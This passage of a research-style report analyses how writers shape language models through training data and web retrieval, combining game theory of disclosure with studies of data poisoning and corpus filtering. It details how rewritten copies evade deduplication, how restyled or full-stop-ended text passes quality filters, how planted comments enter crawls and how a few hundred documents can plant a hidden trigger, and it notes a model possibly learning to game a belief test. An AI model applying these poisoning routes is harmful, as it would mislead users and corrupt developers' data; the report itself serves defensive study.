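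Comparing a model's answers across languages can miss a slant that appears in both. DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answers about China won only 59% of comparisons with its English ones, but the English answers were already very favourable, and described China's political system as a "whole-process people's democracy". *Cross-Model Audit* therefore compared models with each other in the same language. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages, with about 40 times the odds of the average model. A shrinking gap between languages could mean that a slant has spread to all of them.

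Developers' own scores need similar care. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude scored 94% for political even-handedness on Anthropic's own evaluation. A test of this kind run in only one language couldn't detect a gap between languages, however well the model scored.

The replication doesn't include the training experiment. The causal evidence still comes from two older Llama models, so it is unclear how strongly the same articles would affect a current model.

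### Can a model learn which sources to trust?

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether training can also teach a model to discount some sources. They used invented names for famous people. Some training documents stated whom a name stood for, for example that "xyz" meant Cleopatra. Others contained questions and answers about xyz, such as what she did for a living. Each statement of whom a name stood for began with one of two random strings of letters, which represented two sources. One source's statements always fitted the questions and answers, while the other's never did.

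The researchers then trained the model on new names, some introduced by each source, without questions and answers to show which source was right. The model later answered questions about these names better when the reliable source had introduced them. The strings had no meaning of their own, so the difference must have come from the sources' records in the earlier documents. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this *implicit meta-learning*, because the model learned how much to learn from each source although nobody had trained it to.

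The effect was small but statistically significant in a 2.8-billion-parameter model. It first became noticeable at one billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. All the experiments used artificial data, and some results remain unexplained. For example, when asked directly whom a name stood for, the model did even better with names from a source it had never seen than with names from the reliable one.

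A good record could also help a source mislead. In one version, each source's record was 95% consistent instead of perfect. The model then absorbed false statements from the usually reliable source more than true statements from the usually unreliable one, even though the questions and answers in its training data contradicted those false statements. A sender could exploit this by lying only about the subject that matters to it and publishing accurate pages on others.

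The model may not have stored which source its information came from. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify which source had introduced a name, using the model's internal activity while it answered a question about that name. In their main set-up, the classifier failed. The model therefore seems to have learned less from the unreliable source during training, and probably didn't retrieve the source when answering and then discount its claims. If so, a developer who later discovered that a trusted source had been lying couldn't rely on the model to revise what it had learned from that source.

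An explicit label only partly worked. In a side experiment, the researchers replaced the random strings with "is" and "is not", so that half of the statements denied the link between a name and a person. The model absorbed the "is" statements better when tested on whom a name stood for, but not when tested on facts about that person's life, such as the country where they lived. A developer who marks a document as false may therefore stop a model from repeating the claim but not from using it in other answers.

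Labels can also signal that a document is useful, as a web address might. Krasheninnikov and colleagues cite work by Allen-Zhu and Li, who put a fixed string in front of useful training documents and found that the model answered questions about those documents better. But Allen-Zhu and Li treated a document as useful if its subject came up often in the corpus, which doesn't mean the document was accurate.

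### Apparent credibility and learned trust

Slocum and colleagues found that more natural signs of credibility made little difference. They had Claude rewrite their training documents so that the same false claims came from well-known people and institutions, from invented ones, or from no identifiable source. Models believed the claims about equally whichever version they were trained on. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also changed the documents in other ways, so the reason is unclear.

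It mattered more whether the documents supported the claim directly and agreed with each other. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, were also harder to implant and easier to dislodge. Recent work has found that a few thousand documents, a tiny fraction of a modern corpus, can change a model's answers on a subject.

Slocum and colleagues' result may differ from that of the invented-names experiment because the model in the latter could predict the questions and answers better by learning which source to use. In Slocum and colleagues' experiment, famous and invented institutions supported the same claim, so distinguishing them would not have improved the model's predictions. This suggests that models learn to discount a source mainly when independent text contradicts it, though nobody seems to have tested this on a full web corpus. If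 this explanation is right, models will be worst at discounting interested sources in data voids.

Training can even teach a model to trust a label that mostly marks false claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false claims and some true ones. Before each document, they put the claim in a special tag, and the document always agreed with the claim. They then put new false claims in the tag and asked simple questions about them. Before this training, the model treated the claim as its own knowledge in 9% of answers. That rose to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000.

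The claims in the tag were mostly false, but the tag predicted the document that followed very well, and training rewards accurate prediction. The same problem could arise on the web, though this is an inference. If many sites copy a state news agency, its statements help predict what other pages contain, and a model could learn to treat the agency as reliable even when it is wrong. Copying would then increase the model's trust in the agency as well as the number of pages that repeat its claims.

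### What a developer should measure

A model's beliefs could depend on how many pages contain a claim, how accurate the sources have been, or what the sources stand to gain. The effects of these factors are hard to separate in ordinary web text, because claims from accurate sources often appear on more pages, and sources with a motive to mislead often have poor records. A developer can separate the effects by inventing publishers and claims, then training copies of a small model on corpora that differ in only one of these factors.

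| Change to the training corpus | Belief follows the number of pages | Belief follows past accuracy | Belief follows motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add four copies of a favourable page | Rises | No change | No change |
| Give the publisher a better record but the same interests | No change | Rises | No change |
| Give the publisher a financial interest in the claim but the same record | No change | No change | Falls |

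A rational reader would ignore the copies but respond to both the record and the interest. The developer should also check that adding four independent pages raises the model's belief, because a model that ignored every additional page would pass the test with copies but learn too little from independent sources.

Motive is the hardest of the three to test, since a model may give less weight to sellers' claims only because sellers have often been wrong. An admission against the source's own interest helps to separate the effect of motive from that of past accuracy. Suppose 30% of a manufacturer's supplements work, and it gives favourable reports on all of those and on 80% of the rest. Its reports are right only 44% of the time. A favourable report raises the probability that a supplement works only from 0.3 to 0.35. But an unfavourable report proves that the supplement is useless, because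 the manufacturer never criticises one that works. A reader who knew only how often the reports were right would treat the admission as slight evidence that the supplement works.

The developer could also use a publisher with no record and an unusual interest, such as an investor who profits if the manufacturer's shares fall. The investor's page should match a disinterested writer's except for the sentence that reveals the interest. If the model gives the investor's criticism less weight, neither the page's tone nor a general distrust of sellers can explain the difference.

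People respond to a source's motives. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites research in which people found scientific work less credible once they learned that it had private funding. *Beyond Skepticism* proposes measuring how much a model's beliefs change in response to a speaker's trustworthiness and incentives. The model shouldn't distrust interested sources completely, since the manufacturer's admission deserves more weight than most disinterested reports.

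A developer can't measure a model's belief in a claim just by asking about it directly. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found 995 questions that a Qwen3 model answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading text to the prompt, its accuracy fell to 33.8%. Across four models, answers were more stable when the model had stronger knowledge of related facts. In a version of Qwen3 trained to reason, for example, misleading answers from other AI agents lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points where its related knowledge was strongest and by 22.6 points where it was weakest. A developer should therefore also ask about the claim's consequences and check whether the model keeps its answer when a user objects.

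It also matters whether the model names its source. "The manufacturer reports that the supplement works" can be true even if the supplement is useless. Before training, the model Sutradhar and Roger used often went along with a false claim in the tag but nearly always mentioned where the claim came from. They therefore counted an answer as belief only if the model acted on the claim without citing the tag.

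They also looked for doubts that the model didn't express. Their method translates the model's internal activity into words and measures how strongly terms such as "false" and "wrong" appear. These terms were prominent when the original model read a false claim in the tag, but not after training. When a model repeats a manufacturer's claim, a developer could use the same method to check whether the model internally represents the claim as false.

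These tests become less reliable once a developer trains on them. In a further stage, Sutradhar and Roger rewarded the model for acting on the claim without mentioning the tag. Its measured belief rose, but they warn that the model may partly have learned to score well on the measure. A developer who wants to know whether a model discounts interested sources should therefore keep some invented publishers, and some kinds of question, out of training.

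## Choosing a rule when writers will adapt to it

A developer who finds that a model trusts interested sources too much can change the corpus policy, but writers will then change what they publish. The developer can announce a fixed policy in advance and keep to it, or judge each text after it appears, using the best available estimate of how writers behave. In theory, committing to a policy can't do worse, because the developer could announce the rule it would have followed anyway. But a fixed rule is hard to keep when it gives a bad answer in a particular case, so the developer needs to know when committing to one would help.

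### A dean who gains nothing by committing

*Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2017) identifies a large class of disclosure problems in which the receiver gains nothing by committing to a rule in advance. In its main example, a professor negotiates a salary with a dean. The dean wants the salary to be as close as possible to the professor's market value, and the professor wants as much as possible. Half of all professors have no evidence of their value and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good news, such as an accepted paper, and are worth 90. The other quarter have bad news, such as a rejection, and are worth 30. Professors can show or hide their news but can't invent any.

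Suppose the dean sets the salary after seeing the evidence. As in Dye's model, professors with good news show it, which earns them 90, and those with bad news hide it. The silent group has two professors without news for every one with bad news, so the dean pays each of them the group's average value, (2 × 60 + 30)/3 = 50.

Now suppose the dean can promise a salary for each kind of evidence in advance. To make professors reveal bad news, the dean must pay more for it than for silence, for example 51 for bad news and 49 for silence. Everyone would then tell the truth, but the right salaries are 30 for bad news and 60 for silence, and both promised salaries are further from these than 50 is. If the dean's loss is the squared error, the average loss rises from 150 to about 171, and a larger gap between the two salaries raises it further. The dean does best by promising 90 for good news and 50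 otherwise, which is what the dean would have paid without a promise.

Promising to ignore silence would also be a mistake. A dean who paid silent professors 60, as if none of them were hiding anything, would have an average loss of 225. Hart and colleagues apply this to the right to remain silent. US courts are not allowed to hold a defendant's silence against them, but the theorem implies that the most accurate rule would count silence against the defendant, even if the court had to commit to the rule in advance. This argument is only about accuracy, and people also defend the right for other reasons, such as protecting suspects from coercion.

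### When the equivalence holds

In an *evidence game*, a sender holds some pieces of genuine evidence and chooses which to show. The general theorem is that, in any such game, every sender gets the same reward in the equilibrium without commitment as under the best rule with commitment. A sender would hide evidence to pass for another sender only if the other were worth more. To separate the two, the receiver, like the dean with bad news, would have to reward the hider more than the sender it imitates, although the hider is worth less.

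The theorem needs several conditions:

- A sender can always show everything it has. If it can pass for a second sender, and the second can pass for a third, then the first can pass for the third as well.
- Every sender wants the highest possible reward, whatever its evidence.
- Whatever the receiver believes, one reward is ideal, and the receiver does worse the further it moves from that reward in either direction. Its payoff also changes smoothly.
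- Senders lean slightly towards the truth. A sender tells the whole truth if hiding something would bring no gain, and there is a tiny chance that it tells the whole truth anyway, so the receiver takes unexpected evidence at face value.

Hart and colleagues split these into seven separate conditions and show by example that the result can fail without any one of them.

The last condition excludes some unhelpful equilibria. If a few professors have both an acceptance and a rejection to show, there is an equilibrium in which nobody shows anything and the dean pays everyone 60. The dean ignores acceptances because he suspects that anyone who shows one is hiding a rejection. That suspicion is far-fetched when such professors are rare, but the usual tests for unreasonable equilibria don't rule this one out. Gieczewski and Titova instead exclude equilibria in which a group of senders could all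 gain by changing their messages together, and they reach the same outcome as Hart and colleagues.

An announcement can therefore help even where the theorem applies. If writers expect a developer to ignore company data, the developer could move both sides to the better equilibrium by announcing that it will use the data.

### When a promise helps

In another of Hart and colleagues' examples, the dean does gain from a promise. Half the professors have no evidence and are worth 60, and the other half have bad news and are worth 30. Those with bad news now want a salary as close to 50 as possible, perhaps because a higher one would bring duties they dislike.

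If the dean promises nothing in advance, professors with bad news hide it. Revealing it would bring them 30, while silence would bring 60 if only the others were silent, and 60 is closer to their ideal of 50. Since everyone is silent, the dean pays everyone 45, with an average loss of 225. If the dean instead promises 30 for bad news and 75 for silence, professors with bad news reveal it, because 30 is closer to their ideal than 75. The dean overpays the other half by 15, but the average loss falls to 112.5. Promising 35 for bad news and 65 for silence reduces the loss to 25, provided that professors who are indifferent tell the truth.

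This works only if the dean keeps the promise. Once a professor stays silent, the dean knows that the right salary is 60 and would like to pay it. But if professors expect 60, the ones with bad news will hide it again.

The same method works in cheap talk. A tourist board with a bias of 0.25 can tell visitors nothing in equilibrium, so their average squared error is 0.083. If a visitor could commit to acting as if the beach were 0.25 better than the board's published score, the board would get exactly what it wanted by publishing the true score. Her error would always be 0.25, so her squared error would fall to 0.0625.

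An AI developer would find it hard to adopt this kind of promise. The receiver gets senders to reveal the truth by giving them more credit than it knows they deserve, so the model would have to overstate the quality of every beach to its users.

### What carries over to web text

Several of the theorem's conditions fit web text quite well. A supplement manufacturer wants the most favourable verdict whatever its tests found. It can usually publish every result, and a company that ran ten trials can publish two and appear to have run only those. Graded answers, such as "some evidence suggests", can be too strong or too weak, just as the salary the dean sets can be too high or too low. Leaks and careless employees occasionally reveal the whole truth.

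When the decision is yes or no, there may be no equilibrium that satisfies the truth-leaning condition. *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games* (Jiang, 2020) gives the example of an aircraft manufacturer that wants a regulator to approve a new design. Half of all designs are bad, and the manufacturer has evidence of this for two thirds of the bad ones. The regulator approves a design only if the probability that it is good is at least 2/3. If the manufacturer hides bad evidence, silence leaves that probability at 1/2, so the regulator rejects every design. The manufacturer then has nothing to lose by disclosing the evidence. But if it always disclosed, silence would raise the probability to 3/4, the regulator would approve when the manufacturer was silent, and the manufacturer would start hiding evidence again. So no equilibrium in this example satisfies the condition.

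The regulator still wouldn't gain from committing to a rule, because its best fixed rule is also to reject every design. It can't reward the disclosure of bad evidence without approving bad aircraft. Hart and colleagues cite an earlier result by Glazer and Rubinstein that, for yes-or-no decisions, some equilibrium always does as well as the best committed rule. A model that either asserts a claim or stays silent makes the same kind of decision as the regulator.

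Other conditions of the theorem fail more clearly. Some senders, like the tourist board that fears disappointing visitors, don't want the highest possible reward. The theorem also assumes the evidence is fixed, so announcing a higher threshold before a manufacturer designs its trial can still help.

The most serious failure is that people can forge evidence on the web. If any professor could forge a convincing acceptance letter for free, they would all have one, and the dean would have to pay everyone 60. The average loss would be 450. A promise wouldn't help, because every professor would submit whatever the dean had promised to pay most for.

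The dean therefore has nothing to gain from committing to a rule when forgery is either impossible or effortless. On the web, forgery is usually possible but takes some effort.

### Faking at a price

Suppose that forging an acceptance letter costs a professor the equivalent of 35 in salary. If the dean pays 90 with a letter and 50 without one, a forger gains 5. As forgeries spread, the average letter is worth less, so the dean pays less for it, until the salary with a letter falls to 85 and forging only breaks even. One letter in eight is then a forgery. If professors with bad news and those with no news forge equally often, the dean's average loss is 200.

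Now suppose the dean promises in advance to pay only 84 for a letter. Forging one then loses money, so every letter is genuine. Each holder is worth 90 and is underpaid by 6, but the average loss is only 159. A dean who couldn't commit would notice that all the letters were genuine and raise the salary to 90, and the forgeries would return.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) studies the case where a bigger lie is worse for the sender, which it places between cheap talk and disclosure. The sender may face audits and penalties, need effort to falsify records, or dislike lying. At almost every level of quality, senders claim more than they would if the receiver already knew the truth, and receivers discount what they say.

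The tourist board example shows how much a penalty for lying can help. Suppose the board's bias is 0.1 and exaggerating by an amount d carries a penalty of d², on the same scale as its loss from a wrong estimate. In the equilibrium that Kartik describes, a board whose beach deserves 0.5 publishes about 0.6, and visitors subtract 0.1. Without the penalty, the board would respond to that subtraction by publishing 0.7. With it, exaggerating slightly more would add as much to the penalty as it took off the loss from a wrong estimate.

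Only the best beaches become hard to tell apart, because the scale stops at 1 and every board with a beach above about 0.86 claims a perfect score. Visitors' average squared error is about 0.0002, compared with 0.031 in the best cheap-talk equilibrium. Kartik proves that some bunching at the top remains however large the penalty for lying, as long as the scale has an upper limit.

The board pays for exaggeration that deceives nobody, but it can't safely stop. If it published a truthful 0.5, visitors would subtract 0.1 and conclude that the beach deserved 0.4. A corpus policy that discounts all promotional claims by the same amount likewise makes an honest company look worse than it is.

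Credulous readers can restrain a sender in a similar way. If some readers take claims at face value, a board that exaggerates too far leaves them with a higher estimate than it wants them to have. This restraint gives little protection against a manufacturer that wants the highest possible estimate.

### How much weight to give a signal that writers can game

Visitors can correct for the board's exaggeration because they know how much to subtract. On the web, some writers game the rules far more than others, and the reader can't tell which. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2022), information is lost because writers differ in this way. One of the paper's applications is a search engine that ranks sites by their text and metadata, which some owners optimise heavily and others hardly at all.

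The following example uses their model with illustrative numbers. Let q be a page's true quality and g its writer's incentive to game, each measured as a difference from its average. The two are independent, and each has a variance of 1. The developer observes a signal, such as how authoritative the page looks, and multiplies it by a weight w to estimate quality. Writers game more when the signal counts for more, so the signal is q + wg. A constant in the rule removes the average amount of gaming. The error in the estimate is

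w(q + wg) − q = (w − 1)q + w²g

Because q and g are independent with variance 1, the expected squared error is

(w − 1)² + w⁴

Here the developer does no better by taking the signal at face value (w = 1) than by ignoring it (w = 0), because the loss is 1 in both cases.

Suppose the developer instead adjusts the weight to suit writers' current behavior. The best weight for a signal q + wg is its covariance with q divided by its variance, which is 1/(1 + w²). In equilibrium this must equal the weight that writers are responding to, so w = 1/(1 + w²), which gives w ≈ 0.68 and a loss of about 0.32.

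A developer who can commit chooses w to minimise the loss, given how writers will respond. Setting the derivative to zero gives 2(w − 1) + 4w³ = 0, so w ≈ 0.59. The loss is then about 0.29.

Frankel and Kartik explain the difference by splitting the loss into two parts. One comes from gaming, which makes the signal less informative, and the other from not making the best use of that signal.

| Weight | Loss from gaming | Loss from not using the signal well | Total loss |
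|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.59 (committed) | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 (equilibrium) | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 1 (face value) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

At the equilibrium weight, the developer is using the signal as well as possible. A slightly lower weight therefore does almost no harm, but it immediately reduces gaming. Lowering the weight by 0.01 cuts the loss from gaming by about 0.006 and adds only about 0.0004 to the other loss. So a rule that writers know in advance should give less weight to a signal they can game than the data seem to justify.

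Once writers have adapted to a weight of 0.59, the developer will be tempted to break the rule, because the best weight for their pages is then 0.74 and switching to it would cut the loss to about 0.26. But writers would respond by gaming more, and continued retraining would bring the weight back towards 0.68.

Signals that are easier to game should get less weight. If writers' incentives to game varied three times as much, the equilibrium weight would be 0.40 and the best committed weight 0.33. Frankel and Kartik suggest, for example, that if the length of a customer's credit history is harder to manipulate than their current credit use, credit scores should depend more on the former and less on the latter. By the same reasoning, a corpus policy should rely more on a site's long-term accuracy than on how authoritative its pages look.

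Frankel and Kartik prove that when quality and gaming are independent, the best weight to commit to is always at least 79% of the equilibrium weight. Their model therefore supports discounting a signal somewhat further, but not discarding it.

This result depends on gaming being independent of product quality. Sellers of the worst products may also buy the most fake reviews. Mild gaming then makes good and bad products look more alike without hiding which is better, so the best rule can be to magnify the remaining differences with a weight above 1. Commitment can also help far more in such cases than the improvement from 0.32 to 0.29. Frankel and Kartik consider only rules that multiply the signal by a constant weight, and a more complicated rule might do better.

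The model also treats everything writers do in response to the rule as gaming. But Dustin Lloyd, the Missouri candidate, responded to chatbots by publishing facts about himself that they lacked. A developer who wants more such pages has a reason to raise the weight. The case for lowering it applies to features that writers can change without telling the reader anything new, such as keywords or an official-looking layout.

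A developer with many competitors has less to gain from committing to put less weight on a signal. Frankel and Kartik point out that a bank that uses credit data less than its rivals do only puts itself at a disadvantage, because borrowers still manage their scores for the other banks. Writers similarly aim at several chatbots at once, so if a small developer lowered its weight alone, it would use the signal less well and writers would game the signal about as much as before. A dominant developer, or several that adopted a common standard, could expect more of the benefit.

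### Demanding more pages than a liar will pay for

So far the developer has chosen how much a signal counts, but many rules instead set a standard that a claim either meets or fails. Moritz Hardt and colleagues model this in *Strategic Classification* (2015) as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting candidates, and Contestant sees the rule and can spend resources to change its own features. Jury therefore chooses the rule that works best after Contestant has responded.

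*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2020) assumes that a candidate chooses the appearance that maximizes its reward for acceptance minus the cost of changing its appearance. A rule therefore deters a false claim only if the lowest cost of meeting the standard is at least as large as the reward for acceptance.

Suppose a chatbot's endorsement is worth $100 to a sender and a convincing fake page costs $2. If the chatbot endorses any claim with at least N supporting pages, a sender with a false claim has to pay $2N. Faking is profitable whenever 2N is less than 100, so N must be at least 50 to remove the profit.

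In general, the number of pages the rule must require is the value of the endorsement divided by the cost of a page. For an endorsement worth 100, the number would be 1,000 if AI reduced the cost of a page to 0.10. If the endorsement were worth 10,000 and a page still cost 2, the number would be 5,000.

This standard excludes many true claims. A sound treatment for a common illness may have hundreds of genuine pages, but one for a rare disease may have only 12, so the model would refuse to endorse it. Its developers could buy the missing 38 pages for 76 and still gain 24. The rule stops a sender who starts with no genuine pages, but it gives an honest sender who has too few a reason to publish fakes. If honest senders refuse, users never hear about the treatment. Sundaram and colleagues cite research showing that rules that protect the decision-maker against gaming can increase the burden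 on the people being judged and treat some of them unfairly.

Fifty pages may not be enough, because some false claims attract sincere support from mistaken people. If a false claim already has 10 sincere pages, its promoter needs only 40 fakes, which cost 80. To deter that promoter, the rule has to require 60 pages, which excludes even more of the true claims.

A developer who checks pages for fakes can require fewer pages. Suppose the developer has a 10% chance of detecting each fake, and rejects the claim if it finds one. A sender with 12 fake pages escapes detection 28% of the time, so the pages bring in 28 on average and cost 24. With 13, they bring in about 25 and cost 26. The developer can therefore require 13 pages instead of 50. But the developer must be able to tell who published a fake, or a competitor could plant one to get a true claim rejected.

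The developer also has to keep checking pages even when the checks find nothing. If the rule works, nobody fakes pages, so the checks look like a waste of money. *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (2019) describes the same problem in a model of group decisions, where the decision-maker commits to paying for checks even though nobody lies in equilibrium. Commitment typically matters when checking is expensive. This is another difference from evidence games, where the receiver can verify whatever it sees at no cost.

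A count of pages puts all claims on a single scale, but real sources have different strengths. Sundaram and colleagues criticise the main results of Hardt and colleagues for assuming that, given any two appearances, at least one can be changed into the other for free. This holds for page counts, because a source can always publish fewer pages for free. But a student with 80 in mathematics and 95 in literature can't get 95 in mathematics and 80 in literature for free, and a student with those scores can't freely make the opposite change. Similarly, a university laboratory may find it hard to obtain press coverage, while a marketing firm may find it hard to obtain a registered trial.

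### Who adapts to whom

A rule deters writers only if it stays in place long enough for them to respond to it. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, show that the order of play depends on how often each side adapts. If the decision-maker updates its rule faster than the people it classifies change their behaviour, those people move first and the rule adapts to them. The researchers observe that this reversal can benefit both sides in standard learning settings, so a slow rule isn't always better.

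A training corpus gives a developer some commitment automatically, because a deployed model doesn't change when writers publish new pages. A company can adjust its retrieval rule much more often. But Caucus AI's experiment suggested that writers can also test their changes within minutes, so it isn't obvious whether the company or the writers lead in retrieval.

Some developers may prefer to keep their rules secret. Sundaram and colleagues note that policymakers sometimes do this to limit gaming, but that outsiders may be able to work out the rules and the law sometimes requires disclosure. Secrecy also weakens deterrence. A sender who knows that the model requires 50 pages has no reason to publish fake pages, while one who guesses that 20 will be enough may publish 20.

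## Comparing the available rules

Developers of almost every large web corpus already remove duplicate pages and filter out pages that look low-quality. Both rules make training more efficient, but neither takes into account who wrote a page or why. There is much less evidence for rules that do, such as reputation weights and audits, and the case for them rests more on theory.

### Removing duplicates

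The usual method, MinHash, compares pages by their short runs of words. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a pipeline that prepares training text in more than a thousand languages. It computes 14 groups of eight numerical fingerprints from the five-word runs on each page, and treats two pages as copies if any whole group matches. Let s be the share of all the runs in the two pages that occur in both. The chance of a match is then

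1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

The chance that deduplication matches two pages is over 99.9% when their similarity s is 0.9, but only 5% when s is 0.5. Suppose a sender changes one word in ten at random. All five words in a five-word run stay the same 59% of the time, so s between the original and the new version is 0.42, and the chance of a match is about 1%. A sender who wants fifty copies in the corpus therefore needs only light rewriting. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) notes that corpora still contain paraphrased templates and redundant pages after aggressive deduplication.

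Such rewrites may influence a capable model about as much as exact copies would. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared how training on a text and training on its translation would change a model's parameters. The two changes were much more alike in stronger models than in weaker ones, where they were often no more alike than changes from unrelated texts. The experiment measured the direction of each change, not the model's resulting beliefs, so the effect on belief is an inference.

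A developer can add a second pass that compares meaning. *DecomposeRL* (2026) does this for a collection of claims used in fact-checking, because MinHash missed paraphrases. But two laboratories that independently reach the same result also write pages with nearly the same meaning, so a strict filter would delete the second page and lose the confirmation that makes the first result more credible.

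Some pipelines even give copied pages extra weight. After keeping one page from each group of copies, the *FineWeb2* pipeline repeats some of those pages up to ten times. The number of repeats depends on the size of the group, because the pipeline's quality filters rejected fewer pages from moderately copied groups than from pages with no copies or very many. This repetition improved models trained on existing text, but a sender who knew the rule could get its page repeated ten times by publishing the right number of copies.

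Honest writers lose little when a developer removes duplicates, unless the developer keeps the wrong copy. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that chooses between matching pages partly by the rank of their sources. If a large site copies a page from a small one, the information stays in the corpus, but the pipeline may remove the small site's original.

### Quality filters

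To build a typical quality filter, a developer picks a collection of good text and trains a small classifier to tell it from ordinary web pages. As *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) explains, the developer then keeps the pages the classifier scores as most likely to belong to the good collection. In a common variant, a language model scores sample pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and the developer trains the classifier to predict those scores.

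A sender can pass such a filter by changing the style of a page. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. With three widely used filters and the standard pass mark of 3, 5% to 7% of the pages failed before the rewrite and passed after it. Part of the problem is in the scores that the classifiers imitate, which come from a language model. On 100 pages whose scores had changed most, human raters gave scores 0.77 points lower on average than that model did.

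In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested filters on deliberately incorrect material from Poison Fountain, a service that feeds AI crawlers text and code that read normally but contain errors. The researchers found invented facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5% of its code samples. Yet 93.6% of its code passed a public filtering pipeline, compared with 95.0% of real code. The researchers conclude that such filters select documents by format and don't check whether the content is correct.

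The same team tested tarpits, which trap web crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Filters let through 16.4% of the tarpits' output, but ending each paragraph with a full stop raised the figure to 91.9%.

*Winter Soldier* (2025), by contrast, found that an off-the-shelf classifier rated every one of its specially crafted documents as low quality, but no one had tried to make those documents look natural. Filters of this kind stop senders who don't tailor their pages to pass them, but a high score shouldn't count as evidence that a page is true. They may also reject an honest writer's plain page on an unfashionable subject. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that one popular filter clearly favours some subjects, such as science.

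### Weights and labels for sources

A developer can instead rate each site by its past accuracy and weight its pages accordingly. This gives a sender a reason to build a good record honestly, but also a reason to buy one. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could have controlled 0.01% of either of two large image datasets by spending about $60 on expired web addresses that the datasets still pointed to. A rating should therefore lapse when a site changes owners.

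A sender can also borrow a reputation by posting on other people's sites. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would end up in a training corpus. They found comments on 3.4% of crawled pages. When they replaced real comments with persuasive text in saved copies of those pages, 71.9% of the planted text survived the extraction of plain text, and 5.5% of that survived filtering:

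0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

A sender who tried every page could reach about 0.13% of the crawl, twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, an open training corpus. Earlier research found that 250 documents can teach a model a hidden trigger. To place that many, a sender would have to visit about 190,000 pages and post on the roughly 6,300 that have comments. The sender would probably need to visit even more pages, because many sites block automated posts and Graf and colleagues didn't test live sites.

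Getting text into the corpus doesn't guarantee much influence. Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on planted text that favoured one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. When this text made up 0.1% of the training data, the largest model's output favoured the same company 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% without the planted text. After ordinary instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, the difference shrank from 19 percentage points to less than 3.

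The remedy is to rate the writer of each passage as well as the site. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers remove comments or filter them separately. Removing every comment would also discard useful ones, such as a patient's report of a side effect.

With source labels, the developer keeps each site's name in the training text so that the model can learn how much weight to give each source on each subject. The experiment with invented names showed that models can learn this to some extent. Labels barely disadvantage honest newcomers, since a new name carries no penalty. But a label that covers a whole page attributes readers' comments to the newspaper, and a site posing as a local newspaper is labeled like a real one. A developer should therefore label comments separately and name a site's owner when it is known.

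### Random audits with lasting exclusion

Suppose again that an endorsement is worth $100 to a sender and a fake page costs $2, so a developer who only counts pages has to require fifty. Now the developer checks some pages at random and permanently excludes any site it catches with a fake. Each fake page has a 5% chance of costing its owner 200 in lost future influence. The expected cost of a page rises to

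2 + 0.05 × 200 = 12

Eight fake pages cost 96 and are still profitable, but nine cost 108, so the developer can require nine pages instead of fifty. An honest sender with 12 genuine pages now passes. This assumes that each fake is on a separate site, which risks losing its own future value of 200. If all the fakes were on one site, it could lose that value only once, and the developer would have to require ten pages.

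The calculation fails for throwaway domains, because a site the sender never meant to use again has no future influence to lose. If the sender uses free web addresses, a fake page costs 2 again, and the developer must again require fifty pages. If each address costs 1, a fake page costs 3, so nine cost 27 and bring in 100, and the developer has to require 34. The network around the Kalamazoo Beacon shows how quickly a sender can set up such sites.

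The developer can respond by counting only pages from sites that have published accurately for some time. If building such a record costs a sender 10, a fake page on a throwaway site again costs 12. But honest new sites also have to wait that long, and for a subject like an election, the wait may last until voting has ended.

The auditor's mistakes do the most harm to large honest publishers. Suppose the developer checks one page in ten, recognises half of the fakes it checks and wrongly condemns 1% of the genuine pages it checks. Each fake then has the 5% chance of detection assumed above, and each genuine page has a 0.1% chance of getting its site excluded. An honest publisher with 1,000 pages would have a 63% chance of being excluded. Lasting exclusion therefore needs a second check and a right of appeal. The auditor also has to ignore readers' comments, or a competitor could get an honest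 site excluded by posting a fake in them.

### Text from before AI was a target

A developer can give extra weight to text from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Unlike every other rule, this one favors text that nobody can rewrite in response, so the old part of the corpus stays as it was when the developer tested it.

Authors can respond by backdating new pages, so a developer should go by the date on which an archive captured a page, not the date printed on it. Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, has such captures, and the *FineWeb2* pipeline used 96 of its snapshots, from 2013 to April 2024. Graf and colleagues suggest comparing snapshots of the same page and treating newly added comments as riskier.

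Old text can also be written to persuade. Supplement manufacturers advertised long before chatbots existed, and governments wrote propaganda for people. A cut-off date removes only what senders wrote with language models in mind.

It also removes honest writers who started later. Dustin Lloyd's page about his campaign in Missouri would carry almost no weight, although it gave chatbots true information that they lacked. So the rule suits subjects whose facts change slowly, such as the chemistry of vitamin C, and is nearly useless for a current election.

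### Paying for content

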